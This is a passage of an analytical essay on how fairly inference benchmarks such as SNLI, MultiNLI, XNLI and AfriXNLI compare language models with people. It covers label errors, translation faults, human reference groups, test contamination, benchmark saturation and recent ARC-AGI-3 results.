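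One item asks whether Mary was kissed, given a text which says that Cleo kissed Alice and that Mary kissed them both. The expected answer is "no", but in NLI terms it should be neutral, because the text doesn't say whether anyone kissed Mary. About 40% of the items ask about kissing, hugging or greeting, which people usually return. On a similar item, a Mistral model answered that the text didn't say whether Molly had hugged John, and the original coders marked this wrong.

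Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*, argue that the original study overestimated people and underestimated models. They gave the same items to 120 crowd workers. Half saw the text and the question together, as in the original study, and half saw the question only after the text had disappeared. The scores for GPT-4 and Falcon in the table come from an earlier version of the paper, Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*.

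| | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| People in the original study | 90 |
| People who could reread the text | 85.2 |
| People who could not | 73.0 |
| Falcon-180B-Chat | 76 |
| GPT-4 | 81 |
| o1-mini and GPT-5 | 100 |

Rakshit and colleagues prefer to compare models with the people who could not reread, because listeners normally hear a sentence only once. But a model can use the whole text when it answers, so the people who could reread are a closer match. Those people still scored four points higher than GPT-4 and nine higher than Falcon, so the reanalysis weakens the original claim about those older models but does not overturn it. The choice of comparison group makes no difference for o1-mini and GPT-5, because both got every item right.

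It is less clear why people who could reread scored lower than those in the original study. Rakshit and colleagues point out that the original average included very easy check questions, such as whether a red door is red. These made up 5% of trials, so perfect answers to them would raise a score of 85.2% only to 85.9%. The rest of the difference may come from testing a different group of people.

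The marking of the models' longer answers was a more serious problem. Rakshit and colleagues had new participants judge 840 of these answers, at least five per item, and counted a coding error when at least 80% of the judges disagreed with the original mark. By that standard, 191 answers had been wrongly marked incorrect and 54 wrongly marked correct. Correcting both kinds of error would raise the models' accuracy by about 16 points. But the judges were ordinary readers who find the items hard themselves, and they did not reach 80% agreement either way on more than a third of the answers.

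Three of the original researchers, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2025), have since extended their claim to larger models. They report in *Language in vivo vs. in silico* that models up to ChatGPT-4 are still worse than people at judging whether sentences are grammatical. The reference group matters for these judgments too, because a model that answered like ordinary speakers would score poorly on a test marked by linguists. Rakshit and colleagues asked their 120 participants to rate seven sentence types that the original team had used as examples, and the average ratings conflicted with linguistic theory on six of them. Many people accept a sentence like "The key to the drawers are on the table", in which the verb agrees with the wrong noun. When Rakshit's team told GPT-4o to answer as a specialist in formal syntax, it matched the theoretical answer on five of the seven.

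### Students, crowd workers and the pronoun "they"

In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) compared 73 people with more than 40 model configurations on 174 Reddit comments containing a form of "they". The task was to decide whether the pronoun referred to a group, to one specific person, or to anyone of a certain kind, as in "any expert worth their salt".

Seven of the participants were local students who had done well in linguistics classes. Another 41 were crowd workers who had listed English language among their skills, and 25 were crowd workers who had not. All were women aged 20 to 27, a group Hartmann expected to be best at the task. Each read a 250-word explanation, saw ten examples and labelled 48 comments. The models received the same explanation without the examples. The most accurate model, Kimi K3, scored 94.5% and could also search the web for the discussion around a comment.

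| Human benchmark | Accuracy (%) | Kimi K3's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers listing English-language skills | 68.5 | 26.0 |
| Other crowd workers | 69.0 | 25.5 |
| Twenty people selected for performance | 78.5 | 16.0 |
| Local students | 80.8 | 13.7 |
| Majority vote of students and the first crowd group | 86.2 | 8.3 |
| Best individual | 95.7 | −1.2 |

Listing English-language skills made no difference, probably because people can list them without having studied linguistics. The students' lead over the crowd workers is uncertain. With only seven students, it was not statistically significant, and two of them had taken a course on gender and sexuality in English, which may have helped them with this pronoun.

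Hartmann chose the group of twenty to resemble the careful assistants a researcher would hire. Hartmann first removed anyone who did worse than chance on comments that needed outside context, then removed the less accurate half of those who remained. Only two of the twenty were local students. The group averaged 2.3 points less than the local students had without any selection, so its average is easier for a model to beat than the selection suggests.

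The best individual's narrow lead over Kimi K3 is weak evidence by itself, because one comment in a set of 48 is worth about two percentage points and the highest of 73 scores is probably partly luck. That person may also have had harder comments than average, since the best model scored only 89.9% on them.

Accuracy here means agreement with Hartmann, who wrote the categories and assigned the gold labels, then checked them against a colleague's labels. Some of the participants' errors exposed a flaw in the scheme. The instructions classed "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but many participants treated a "they" that referred to either word as generic. Hartmann later revised the categories. Accepting the generic answer would have raised the selected group's score by about one point.

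The mix of comments had a larger effect. The test contains similar numbers of all three uses, but the plural is by far the most common in ordinary text, and Kimi K3 made no mistakes on it. Hartmann estimates that on a natural mix the model would score 98.6% and the selected group 92.3%, which would reduce the model's lead from 16 points to about 6.

### A typical person, a trained annotator or an expert

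Comparing a model with a typical person shows whether it draws the conclusions that most readers would. This comparison suits SNLI and MultiNLI, whose definition of entailment relies on ordinary readers. People should have the same access to the text as the model. A single person's score is a better basis for this comparison than a group's vote.

A trained annotator is the right comparison for someone deciding whether a model can take over labelling work. The annotator has learned a particular set of categories, so the model needs the same guidelines and examples. On Hartmann's task, Kimi K3 did much better than the average student annotator, but people were still useful for finding faults in the categories.

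Experts are the better standard for scientific papers because comparing a model with them shows whether it can follow a text as well as the people it was written for. This holds even under the usual definition of entailment, since the typical reader of a hardware paper works on hardware. RoBERTa's near-tie with non-experts on MSciNLI shows only that it could sort the sentences about as well as people who did not know the subject.

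## XNLI: the gap in other languages

The human score usually cited for XNLI, the most widely used inference test in languages other than English, comes from people who read only English and never saw the test's items. Models appear to score well below people in Urdu or Swahili partly because they are compared with that score and partly because the translations contain mistakes.

### One set of labels for fifteen languages

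Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018) collected new English items for *XNLI* because the labels of MultiNLI's test set are private. They took 250 sentences from each of ten text sources and had MultiNLI's crowd workers write three hypotheses for each sentence, one per label. Professional translators then translated the 7,500 pairs into 14 languages, including French, German, Thai, Swahili and Urdu. The researchers copied the English labels without labelling the translations separately, so every language has the same items and the same answers. Researchers usually fine-tune models on English MultiNLI and then test them in the other languages.

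The translators received premises and hypotheses separately, so that they would not add context from one to the other. This also allowed translations that made some labels incorrect. In one English pair, "standing" in the premise entails "upright" in the hypothesis. The Chinese hypothesis has "sitting upright", which contradicts the premise, but the label is still entailment.

*Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning* (Agrawal, Fazili and Jyothi, 2024) gives an Urdu example of a translation error. The English premise calls a day "pretty scary", which contradicts the hypothesis that it was relaxing. The Urdu premise calls the day beautiful, because the translator kept "pretty" and left out "scary". A model that answered "neutral" was marked wrong, although that answer is reasonable for the Urdu text.

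### What relabelling found

Conneau and colleagues had two bilingual annotators relabel samples of XNLI in English and French. The annotators chose the original label 85% of the time in English and 83% in French, and the researchers concluded that translation had preserved the meaning.

French was a favourable case compared with Hindi and Urdu. Agrawal and colleagues had native speakers relabel 200 items per language, with a third person settling disagreements. The new labels matched the originals on 90.5% of English items, 66.5% of Hindi items and 60% of Urdu items.

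Some of that drop could come from the annotators, since different people worked on each language and the Hindi and Urdu speakers agreed with each other less often. The researchers therefore also had annotators label Google translations of the English items. Their labels matched the original ones 80% of the time in Hindi and 71% in Urdu, which is 13.5 and 11 points higher than with the professional translations. Sampling error would not explain differences that large, so the professional translations had made a substantial share of the original labels wrong.

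Other teams found similar problems to different degrees. *XNLI 2.0* (2023) reports mistranslations and provides new translations, while *Myanmar XNLI* (2025) found that few labels had changed in its Burmese version.

### A human score borrowed from English

In *XTREME*, a suite of nine multilingual tests, Hu, Ruder and colleagues (2020) list human accuracy on XNLI as 92.8%, a figure taken from Nangia and Bowman's study of English MultiNLI. They acknowledge in a footnote that human performance may vary by language but call the English score a reasonable proxy. The best model fine-tuned only on English examples was XLM-R, a relative of RoBERTa pretrained on web text in 100 languages. It averaged 79.2%, an apparent gap of almost 14 points.

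It is a poor proxy where the labels are wrong, because even a perfect reader of Urdu would lose marks on mistranslated items. The relabelling studies give a rough human score in the language itself. The Spanish figure below comes from *AmericasNLI* (2021), in which Ebrahimi, Mager and colleagues relabelled 450 items. XLM-R's scores come from Agrawal and colleagues.

| Language | People's match with the original label (%) | XLM-R's accuracy (%) |
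|---|---|---|
| English | 81.8 to 90.5 in three studies | 89.3 |
| French | 83.0 | 83.5 |
| Spanish | 71.6 | 84.8 |
| Hindi | 66.5 | 77.2 |
| Urdu | 60.0 | 74.0 |

In Urdu, XLM-R scores 19 points below the borrowed score but 14 points above the annotators who read Urdu. XLM-R had learned MultiNLI's labelling patterns from hundreds of thousands of examples, while the annotators had three lines of instructions, so its lead almost certainly does not mean that it understood Urdu better than they did. Some artifacts also survive translation. In all 15 languages, a word for "no", "not" or "never" is among the two strongest clues to contradiction, so a model can sometimes guess the label of the original English pair even when the translation no longer makes sense.

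### Separating language, translation and inference

A model can score low in a language because it saw too little text in that language, because the translation is faulty, or because it is bad at inference. The English items test only inference, and XLM-R scores 89.3% on them, so weak inference is unlikely to explain much of a score in the seventies in another language.

To separate the other two causes, Agrawal and colleagues gave XLM-R four versions of each test, using Google Translate.

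| XLM-R's accuracy (%) | French | Hindi | Urdu | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Professional translation | 83.5 | 77.2 | 74.0 | 72.7 |
| B. Professional translation, put back into English by machine | 83.7 | 79.2 | 73.6 | 71.9 |
| C. Machine translation of the English original | 85.3 | 82.1 | 81.8 | 77.3 |
| D. Machine translation, put back into English by machine | 86.6 | 85.1 | 84.8 | 83.6 |

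In versions B and D, the model reads only English, so its knowledge of Urdu doesn't affect its score. A professional translator produced the Urdu in B, and a machine produced it in D. Scores are 11.2 points higher on D than on B for Urdu and 11.7 points higher for Swahili, but only 2.9 points higher for French. XLM-R scores 15.3 points lower in Urdu than in English, so the professional translation seems to account for most of that gap.

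D differs from C only by an added translation into English, so comparing the two shows the effect of the model's knowledge of the language. The translation raised accuracy by 1.3 points for French, 3.0 for Hindi and Urdu, and 6.3 for Swahili. The gains were generally larger for languages with less text in XLM-R's pretraining data, which had about 50 gigabytes of French, 20 of Hindi, 6 of Urdu and less than 2 of Swahili. These gains are minimum estimates of the effect, since translating a text again also loses some of its meaning.

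Machine translation tends to be literal, which may make the items easier, but this is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference between B and D. *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2020) showed that translating the two sentences separately can reduce the words they share, a cue models rely on. Taking this into account raised the best XNLI scores by 2.8 to 4.3 points, depending on the method. But when Agrawal and colleagues trained XLM-R on paraphrases, which should make it less dependent on exact wording, the difference between B and D was still 9.2 points in Urdu and 10.5 in Swahili. Urdu speakers also recovered the labels 11 points more often from the machine translations.

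### Indigenous languages of the Americas

XLM-R was pretrained on at least some text in every XNLI language. Ebrahimi and colleagues had part of the Spanish XNLI translated into ten languages that were not in its pretraining data, and tested it on those. They then tried two ways to improve its accuracy. One was to continue pretraining on the text in each language that they had also used to train their translation systems. The other was to fine-tune on training items that those systems had translated.

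| XLM-R's accuracy (%) | English training only | With extra text in the language | With translated training items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asháninka | 37.9 | 39.5 | 42.5 |
| Aymara | 36.1 | 43.5 | 50.0 |
| Bribri | 39.7 | 38.1 | 51.4 |
| Guaraní | 39.5 | 52.4 | 58.9 |
| Nahuatl | 42.6 | 46.2 | 55.3 |
| Otomí | 37.8 | 37.0 | 36.0 |
| Quechua | 37.2 | 61.8 | 59.9 |
| Rarámuri | 36.4 | 39.8 | 42.0 |
| Shipibo-Konibo | 40.5 | 41.3 | 52.0 |
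| Wixarika | 37.2 | 37.3 | 43.2 |

Guessing would score 33%, and the same English-trained model averaged 74% on XNLI's own languages. In Quechua, extra text raised accuracy by almost 25 points while the inference training and test items stayed the same, so a lack of text must have been a major cause of the low score. Neither remedy helped in Otomí, where the test uses a variety with fewer than 100 speakers.

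The scores in the last column overstate how well the models could reason. Their average was 49.1%, but hypothesis-only models averaged 44.2%.

Bribri, which has about 7,000 speakers in Costa Rica, is the only one of the ten languages with a human score. An annotator's labels matched the originals on 76.4% of 450 items, 25 points above the best model. In Spanish, which the translators worked from, labels for the same items matched 71.6% of the time, so faulty translation does not explain the model's result. The gap was real in 2021, though the model was small.

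### African languages

*IrokoBench* (Adelani, Ojo and colleagues, 2024) introduced AfriXNLI, a test of 600 XNLI items in 16 African languages. Professionals translated the items into 15 of the languages, and the Swahili version came from XNLI. The table compares GPT-4o, prompted without solved examples, with AfroXLMR-76L, a much smaller model pretrained on all of these languages and fine-tuned on English inference data.

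| Accuracy (%) | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, items machine-translated into English | AfroXLMR-76L |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.2 | – | 88.2 |
| French | 82.3 | 73.8 | 83.3 |
| Hausa | 75.2 | 54.8 | 73.3 |
| Xhosa | 72.0 | 58.2 | 73.0 |
| Amharic | 71.8 | 63.8 | 78.5 |
| Sesotho | 71.8 | 58.0 | 70.8 |
| Swahili | 71.5 | 58.5 | 73.3 |
| Shona | 71.3 | 58.2 | 70.8 |
| Oromo | 71.2 | 55.5 | 69.3 |
| Luganda | 69.8 | 54.3 | 68.0 |
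| Igbo | 68.2 | 53.3 | 70.0 |
| Kinyarwanda | 68.0 | 52.8 | 65.8 |
| Zulu | 67.5 | 52.8 | 72.5 |
| Yoruba | 64.5 | 53.5 | 63.2 |
| Twi | 55.8 | 45.7 | 59.5 |
| Wolof | 52.7 | 38.8 | 51.8 |
| Ewe | 45.0 | 42.8 | 58.3 |
| Lingala | 32.7 | 32.3 | 33.3 |

Translating the items into English lowered GPT-4o's score in every language, even French. The test is informative only if the translation system handles the language better than the model does, and for GPT-4o it evidently did not. The average score of Gemma 2 27B, a weaker model, rose from 42.8% to 49.0% with translation, so some of its errors came from the languages themselves.

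The low Lingala scores probably come from a fault in the data. Both models scored at chance, with or without translation, yet GPT-4o answered 61% of four-option exam questions correctly in Lingala. A model that can answer questions about international law in Lingala should do better than chance on simple inference. Wrongly matched sentences or labels would produce this pattern, though no one seems to have checked for them. Without Lingala, GPT-4o's average across the African languages is 66.4%, about 23 points below its English score.

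A shortage of text explains some of the remaining differences. Ewe, Twi and Wolof each have fewer than 50 million characters of available web text and have the lowest scores after Lingala. But Luganda has equally little text, and GPT-4o scored almost 70% on it. AfriXNLI appears to have no human score, so it is unclear how much of the 23 points a native speaker would also lose.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

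Some recent high scores do not show that the gap has closed. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (Ogunade, 2026) tested a public version of XLM-R that scored 100% on AfriXNLI's English items and 97.8% on its Swahili ones, but averaged 52.3% on 15 other African languages. AfriXNLI's English items are almost all exact copies of XNLI items, and its Swahili version also comes from XNLI, so the model had probably trained on the test items. The model's documentation does not specify which parts of the data it used.

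Comparing a model's scores on the development and test items can reveal such exposure. A second model in the study, which its developers say they trained on XNLI's development set, scored 99.3% on the Swahili development items but 74.2% on the test items. It also had the highest average on the 15 other languages, 54.5%. All three models in the study are small, so these scores are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

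*Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) reports XNLI scores for a small prompted model from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash. It scored 73% in both English and Spanish, 67% in Bulgarian, and lowest in Thai. The gap between English and Spanish had disappeared, but the model was less accurate in both languages than a fine-tuned XLM-R.

No inference scores by language seem to exist for the leading models of 2026. The closest evidence comes from MGSM, a set of school maths problems translated into ten languages. On the original test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.6% in English and averaged 92.2% in the other languages. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) corrected errors in the data and in the program that extracts the answers. With these corrections, the model scored 99.6% in English and averaged 99.5% in the other languages, including 99.2% in Swahili. *Are Multilingual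 Models Actually Improving?* (2026) reports a gap between languages of 0.4 points for Gemini 3 Flash on a later revision of the test. Maths problems depend less on subtle differences in meaning than inference items do, but a model that solves nearly all of them in Swahili must understand the language fairly well.

The gap has closed most clearly in French, where XLM-R already matched the bilingual annotators. It has probably closed in Spanish and German too, since XLM-R's scores on machine-translated items in both languages were within about four points of its English score. In Hindi and Urdu, models score higher than the people who relabelled the items, but XNLI has too many wrong labels to show whether the models or the people read better. Current models may well have caught up in Swahili, though no clean inference test confirms it. For most of the other African languages, the latest scores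 from a large model, from 2024, were far below English. In Bribri, the latest measurement is a 25-point gap from 2021.

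## What a gap or a tie says about understanding and progress

Equal scores on an inference test show that a model and a group of people understand language equally well only if the test meets four requirements: its items are a fair sample of the inferences readers make, its labels are correct, people and models take it under the same conditions, and no shortcut leads to a high score. A claim that models fall short of people depends on the same requirements. The table lists other possible explanations for a tie or a gap when one of them isn't met.

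| Condition that fails | Another explanation for a tie | Another explanation for a gap |
|---|---|---|
| The items are a fair sample | The test leaves out the kinds of inference that models find hard | The test's makers chose items that a model gets wrong |
| The labels are correct | The model learned the annotators' mistakes | The model's right answers count as wrong |
| People and models take the test under the same conditions | The model had far more practice | The people had instructions that the model lacked |
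| No shortcut leads to a high score | The model used surface cues | The model relied on a cue that fails on this test, but could learn not to |

Most of these explanations apply to at least one well-known inference test. SNLI's photo captions seldom involve time or belief, ANLI consists of items that particular models got wrong, and BERT learned MultiNLI from 393,000 examples while people saw 20. BERT failed HANS because it relied on word overlap, but it got every item right after extra training.

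Wrong labels usually make a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose that a share $e$ of the labels on a three-label test are wrong at random, that neither people nor models can predict which ones, and that all mistakes are spread evenly over the other two labels. Then

$$\text{measured gap} = \left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}e\right) \times \text{true gap}.$$

If 5% of the labels are wrong, a true gap of 10 points appears as about 9. If 40% are wrong, roughly the share that native speakers rejected in Urdu XNLI, it appears as 4.

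Testing people and models under different conditions can create a gap in scores where there is none in ability. Shalom Lappin's *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* describes an example from grammar. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", the verb "holds" has to agree with "man". In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues found that versions of GPT-2 and RoBERTa did worse than chance on such sentences, while people generally did better. Lampinen pointed out in 2024 that the people had received instructions and the models had not. With two example sentences in the prompt, a model with 7 billion parameters did at least as well as people, and one with 70 billion beat them on almost every type of sentence. Lampinen tested different models from Lakretz, so the examples may not explain the whole improvement.

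Even if understanding requires mastering inference, a low score is no easier to interpret than a high one, because faults in the test can also produce low scores.

### What a perfect test would leave open

A test that met all four conditions could show that a model draws the same conclusions as people. Whether that counts as understanding depends on how understanding is defined. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), Samuel Bowman, who helped build SNLI and MultiNLI, accepts their argument if meaning is a relation between language and the world outside it. He points out that the argument then predicts nothing about tasks whose input and output are both text. Inference scores therefore cannot be evidence for or against it. Under this definition of meaning, a translation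 program could build a detailed model of the world from text, use it to interpret every sentence, and still have no access to meaning.

Others want evidence beyond right answers. Declerck and colleagues argue that people can explain their answers, so a system should be able to do the same before anyone calls it superhuman. They cite question-answering systems that turned out to choose the best-matching answer from stored knowledge without reading the passage, a possibility not discussed in the original papers. Today's models readily give explanations, but these may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Researchers found in 2020 that a model could give contradictory explanations for the same input. Checking explanations can therefore reveal warning signs, but it cannot prove that a model reasoned well.

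### Old failures and current models

Lappin concludes that language models rely mainly on sophisticated pattern recognition rather than deep reasoning that works in any subject. The main argument is that models do well on problems like those they trained on but much worse on unfamiliar ones. Lappin rejects both the view that models only repeat their training data and the view that they have general intelligence.

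Lappin's paper is from June 2026, but its evidence on inference comes from three much older studies. Two of them, from 2019 and 2021, tested BERT. One found that BERT's accuracy fell sharply on inference datasets it had not trained on, and the other is Talman and colleagues' experiment with deleted words. The newest models in the third study, by Sadat and Caragea, were Llama-2 and Mistral. These studies don't show how well the models of 2026 handle unfamiliar inferences.

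Sadat and Caragea's results also support the argument less than they seem to. RoBERTa trailed experts by 12 points, but it lost only about 2 points when the test came from an area of computer science missing from its training data, so most of the gap was already there on familiar subjects. Moving between areas of computer science is a small change, though.

Outside inference, Lappin cites planning tests, such as finding the shortest route through a set of points, in which GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 became less accurate as the problems grew. The researchers did not test people, who would surely also do worse on larger problems, so the decline does not show a gap between models and people. In a study of 200 neurological image quizzes, OpenAI's o4-mini-high scored over 90% and beat four medical experts. Lappin treats this success as pattern recognition too, partly because models generally did as well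 without the images, and warns that the quizzes may have been in the models' training data.

If both low and high scores can be signs of pattern recognition, then accuracy alone cannot show whether a model understands. Lappin's view can still be tested, because it predicts that models will do badly on tasks unlike anything in their training.

Bowman warns against "underclaiming", which means describing the best systems as less capable than they are. One main cause is that researchers cite the failures of old models as if they applied to new ones. In a well-known 2017 study, altered passages fooled reading comprehension models but not people. The table compares the F1 scores of the best model in that study and a later one.

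| Model | Ordinary items | First altered set | Second altered set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet, 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| XLNet, 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

The error rate on the altered passages had roughly halved in two years, but papers kept citing the 2017 results as evidence about current systems. This was partly because careful analysis takes time. Bowman looked at ten randomly chosen analysis papers from a 2021 conference and found that none covered a model released after summer 2019 and five covered only BERT. A review of such work would compare the successes of new models with the failures of old ones.

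Adversarial tests can mislead in the same way. Some papers cite low ANLI scores as proof that models cannot handle negation or numbers, without mentioning that the items were chosen because a model got them wrong. Bowman notes that one could build a test this way on which a careful person scored zero, since careful people sometimes disagree with the majority label.

Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether that model is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to make it or a similar model fail. Lappin names the models but does not mention that far stronger ones existed by 2026.

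No matching rule applies to successes, because Bowman expects developers to preserve them from one generation of models to the next while working to remove failures. Natural language inference is a partial exception, since prompted models from 2024 and 2026 have scored lower on MultiNLI than a fine-tuned RoBERTa from 2019.

A failure found in older models may also persist in newer ones. Models as recent as GPT-5.6 Luna still ignored an inserted "not" in about half the questions they had previously answered correctly. Researchers could report such results under Bowman's rule, and readers would know which ones still apply.

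Bowman gives two practical reasons to avoid underclaiming. A company that can see its system working will not believe researchers who say the system understands nothing, and may then ignore their warnings about real harms such as bias. Governments and researchers also need an accurate picture of what models can do to prepare for stronger ones.

Declerck and colleagues worry about exaggeration in the other direction, but their conclusion is compatible with Bowman's. They hold that the evidence available in 2023 did not show that either models or people were better. That still seems right for MultiNLI, but too cautious for some other tests. On some HANS items, for example, BERT scored near zero and people clearly did better.

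### Human level, ranking and training

A benchmark can show whether models have reached human level, which of two models is better, or whether a model is improving during training. It can be useless for one of these purposes and still be useful for another. ANLI, for instance, has no proper human score, but it separates weak models from strong ones.

Madaan and colleagues examined how well inference tests rank models and track progress during training. In both model families they tested, larger models clearly outscored smaller ones on SNLI, MultiNLI, HANS and ANLI. But on αNLI, where the task is to choose the better explanation, the 405-billion-parameter Llama model did no better than the 70-billion-parameter one, which scored about 86%.

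A test is saturated when better models no longer score higher on it. This can happen below the human score if the remaining items have disputed labels, while another test can still distinguish between models that score above humans. A clear example of saturation comes from the ARC-AGI visual puzzle tests. ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list of scores from the foundation behind the tests, shows ten releases between June and November 2026 with exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Seven of them also have scores on the newer ARC-AGI-3, ranging from 35% to 100%, so the older test no longer showed large differences between the models.

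Madaan and colleagues trained two models from scratch, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and tested them repeatedly during training. They used a rank correlation called Kendall's tau to measure how steadily the scores rose. It is 1 if the score rises from each test to the next and 0 if there is no trend.

| Steadiness of accuracy during training | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
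|---|---|---|
| αNLI | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| MultiNLI | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| HANS | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| SNLI | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| ANLI | – | 0.67 |

If no scores are tied, the chance that the later of two randomly chosen tests has the higher score is $(1 + \tau)/2$. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this is 67% on MultiNLI and only 53% on SNLI, so a rise in its SNLI score was almost no evidence that it had improved. This is mainly because the small model never got above chance on SNLI, MultiNLI or HANS during this training, so there was little progress to track. The larger model began to improve on ANLI after about 250 billion tokens, and the benchmarks tracked its progress much better.

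Accuracy also hides small improvements, because it changes only when a model's top answer changes. When accuracy was replaced with the probability the model gave to the correct answer, the small model's figure rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on SNLI and from 0.34 to 0.51 on MultiNLI. This probability is a better measure to follow when training a small model, although it still fluctuates too much to compare two nearby points in training.

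These results show that inference tests could rank the base models of 2024. Whether they can still rank the leading models of 2026 is unknown, because developers seldom report inference scores.

### Four criteria for a useful benchmark

Bowman and Dahl proposed four criteria for tests of language understanding in 2021, and believed that no difficult, broad test then met all of them:

1. A good score should mean that a model can do the task reliably on the kind of text the test covers.
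2. The labels should be correct and unambiguous.
3. The test should be large or hard enough to detect any difference between models that matters.
4. The test should reveal harmful social biases and should not reward them.

The first criterion requires a test to cover the full range of language in its field and to contain too few artifacts for a model to approach human scores by using them. SNLI meets neither requirement. MultiNLI covers far more kinds of English but also has artifacts. Experts who write test sets, such as SuperGLUE's diagnostic set, tend to focus on phenomena they already study, so these sets are useful for finding particular faults but give a skewed picture of the whole task.

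Bowman and Dahl distinguish labeling problems caused by carelessness or vague instructions from real differences of interpretation. They ask, for example, whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most Americans would say no, but some officials have argued that a burrito is a sandwich. More labels per item can correct carelessness, and pilot studies can fix the instructions, but neither removes a real difference of interpretation. Test makers can discard such items or accept more than one answer. ANLI's checkers did well, since a linguist later rejected only 2% to 3% of the labels.

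The third criterion becomes harder to meet as models improve. Let $d$ be the share of items that exactly one of two models gets right, and let $\delta$ be the difference between their accuracies. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs about

$$n \approx \frac{7.8\,d}{\delta^2}$$

items. If $d$ is 10%, MultiNLI's 19,643 test pairs can detect a difference of 0.6 points, RTE's 3,000 items can detect 1.6 points, and the 1,200 items in ANLI's third round can detect 2.5 points. That is enough to separate a small model from a large one, but not to separate close rivals. The last increase in size in Bajaj and colleagues' MultiNLI experiments added only 0.1 points. Confirming a gain that small would take about 156,000 items, even if the two models differed on just 2% of them.

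Bowman and Dahl say that detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many items as detecting one from 80% to 81%. The formula above gives that ratio only if $d$ stays the same. More accurate models make fewer errors, so they usually differ on fewer items. If $d$ falls in proportion to the error rate, the test needs to be about ten times as large. Even that is expensive. Bowman and Dahl estimate that 500,000 inference items with ten labels each would cost over a million dollars at $15 an hour.

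Inference benchmarks are weakest at detecting social bias. MultiNLI scoring does not penalise a model for assuming that a nurse is a woman, and such assumptions may even raise its score on text written by crowd workers. Bowman and Dahl suggest reporting separate bias tests alongside the main score. SuperGLUE includes one, AX-g, but most papers reporting SuperGLUE results left it out.

### How quickly a gap can close

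Gaps on other tests have recently closed much faster than those on inference tests. In 2023, Declerck and colleagues still listed mathematical word problems among the tasks on which people were far ahead, scoring 87% to the models' 54.2%. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics, such as the cycle double cover conjecture, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

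ARC-AGI-3 is a more direct comparison because it came with human scores. Its puzzles are small video games on a grid of coloured squares, with no words or instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Each game has at least six levels, and the score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported that people could solve every game, while the best models scored under 1%.

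| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup (%) | Adapted setup (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models | Under 1 | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43 | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |

The May score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the September scores come from its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3% in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026).

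The standard setup discards a model's reasoning after each action and keeps only the notes the model wrote. The adapted setup keeps the reasoning and summarises older material when the record gets too long. This difference affected scores more than how long the model reasoned. Across its reasoning settings, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% on the standard setup, and between 96.7% and 99.9% on the adapted one.

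Which setup is fairer depends on the purpose. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize defended the standard setup because it tests every company's models in the same way. That makes it better for ranking them. The adapted setup seems fairer for comparing models with people, since people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Like the human players, the model has no code interpreter in that setup.

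ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and the human score of 100% does not mean that each of them solved every game. The human standard for a level is the median number of actions among players who completed it, so it leaves out those who gave up or failed. The headline figures therefore somewhat overstate the original gap between a model and a typical person. By September, the gap had reversed, and GPT-6 Astra with the adapted setup needed fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels.

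This result counts against a strong version of Lappin's claim, because the games were designed to be unlike existing ones. It is not decisive, since developers may have trained their models on similar games. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, for which a developer could generate and solve millions of similar puzzles. As evidence, it reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think matched number codes to the correct colours without being told the code. This suggests that the model had seen ARC puzzles in training, but it does not show how much they raised its score. ARC Prize also cautions that the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most real-world problems.

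Gaps on inference tests might close just as fast if developers reported their scores. ARC Prize lists ARC-AGI-3 results for 19 releases from July to November 2026, while no ANLI score appears to exist for any leading model of 2025 or 2026. Models would still not get a perfect inference score, because some labels are disputed. A model that does research mathematics can miss inference items because a proof has to follow stated rules, while an item's label depends on where a few annotators drew the line between "probably" and "definitely".
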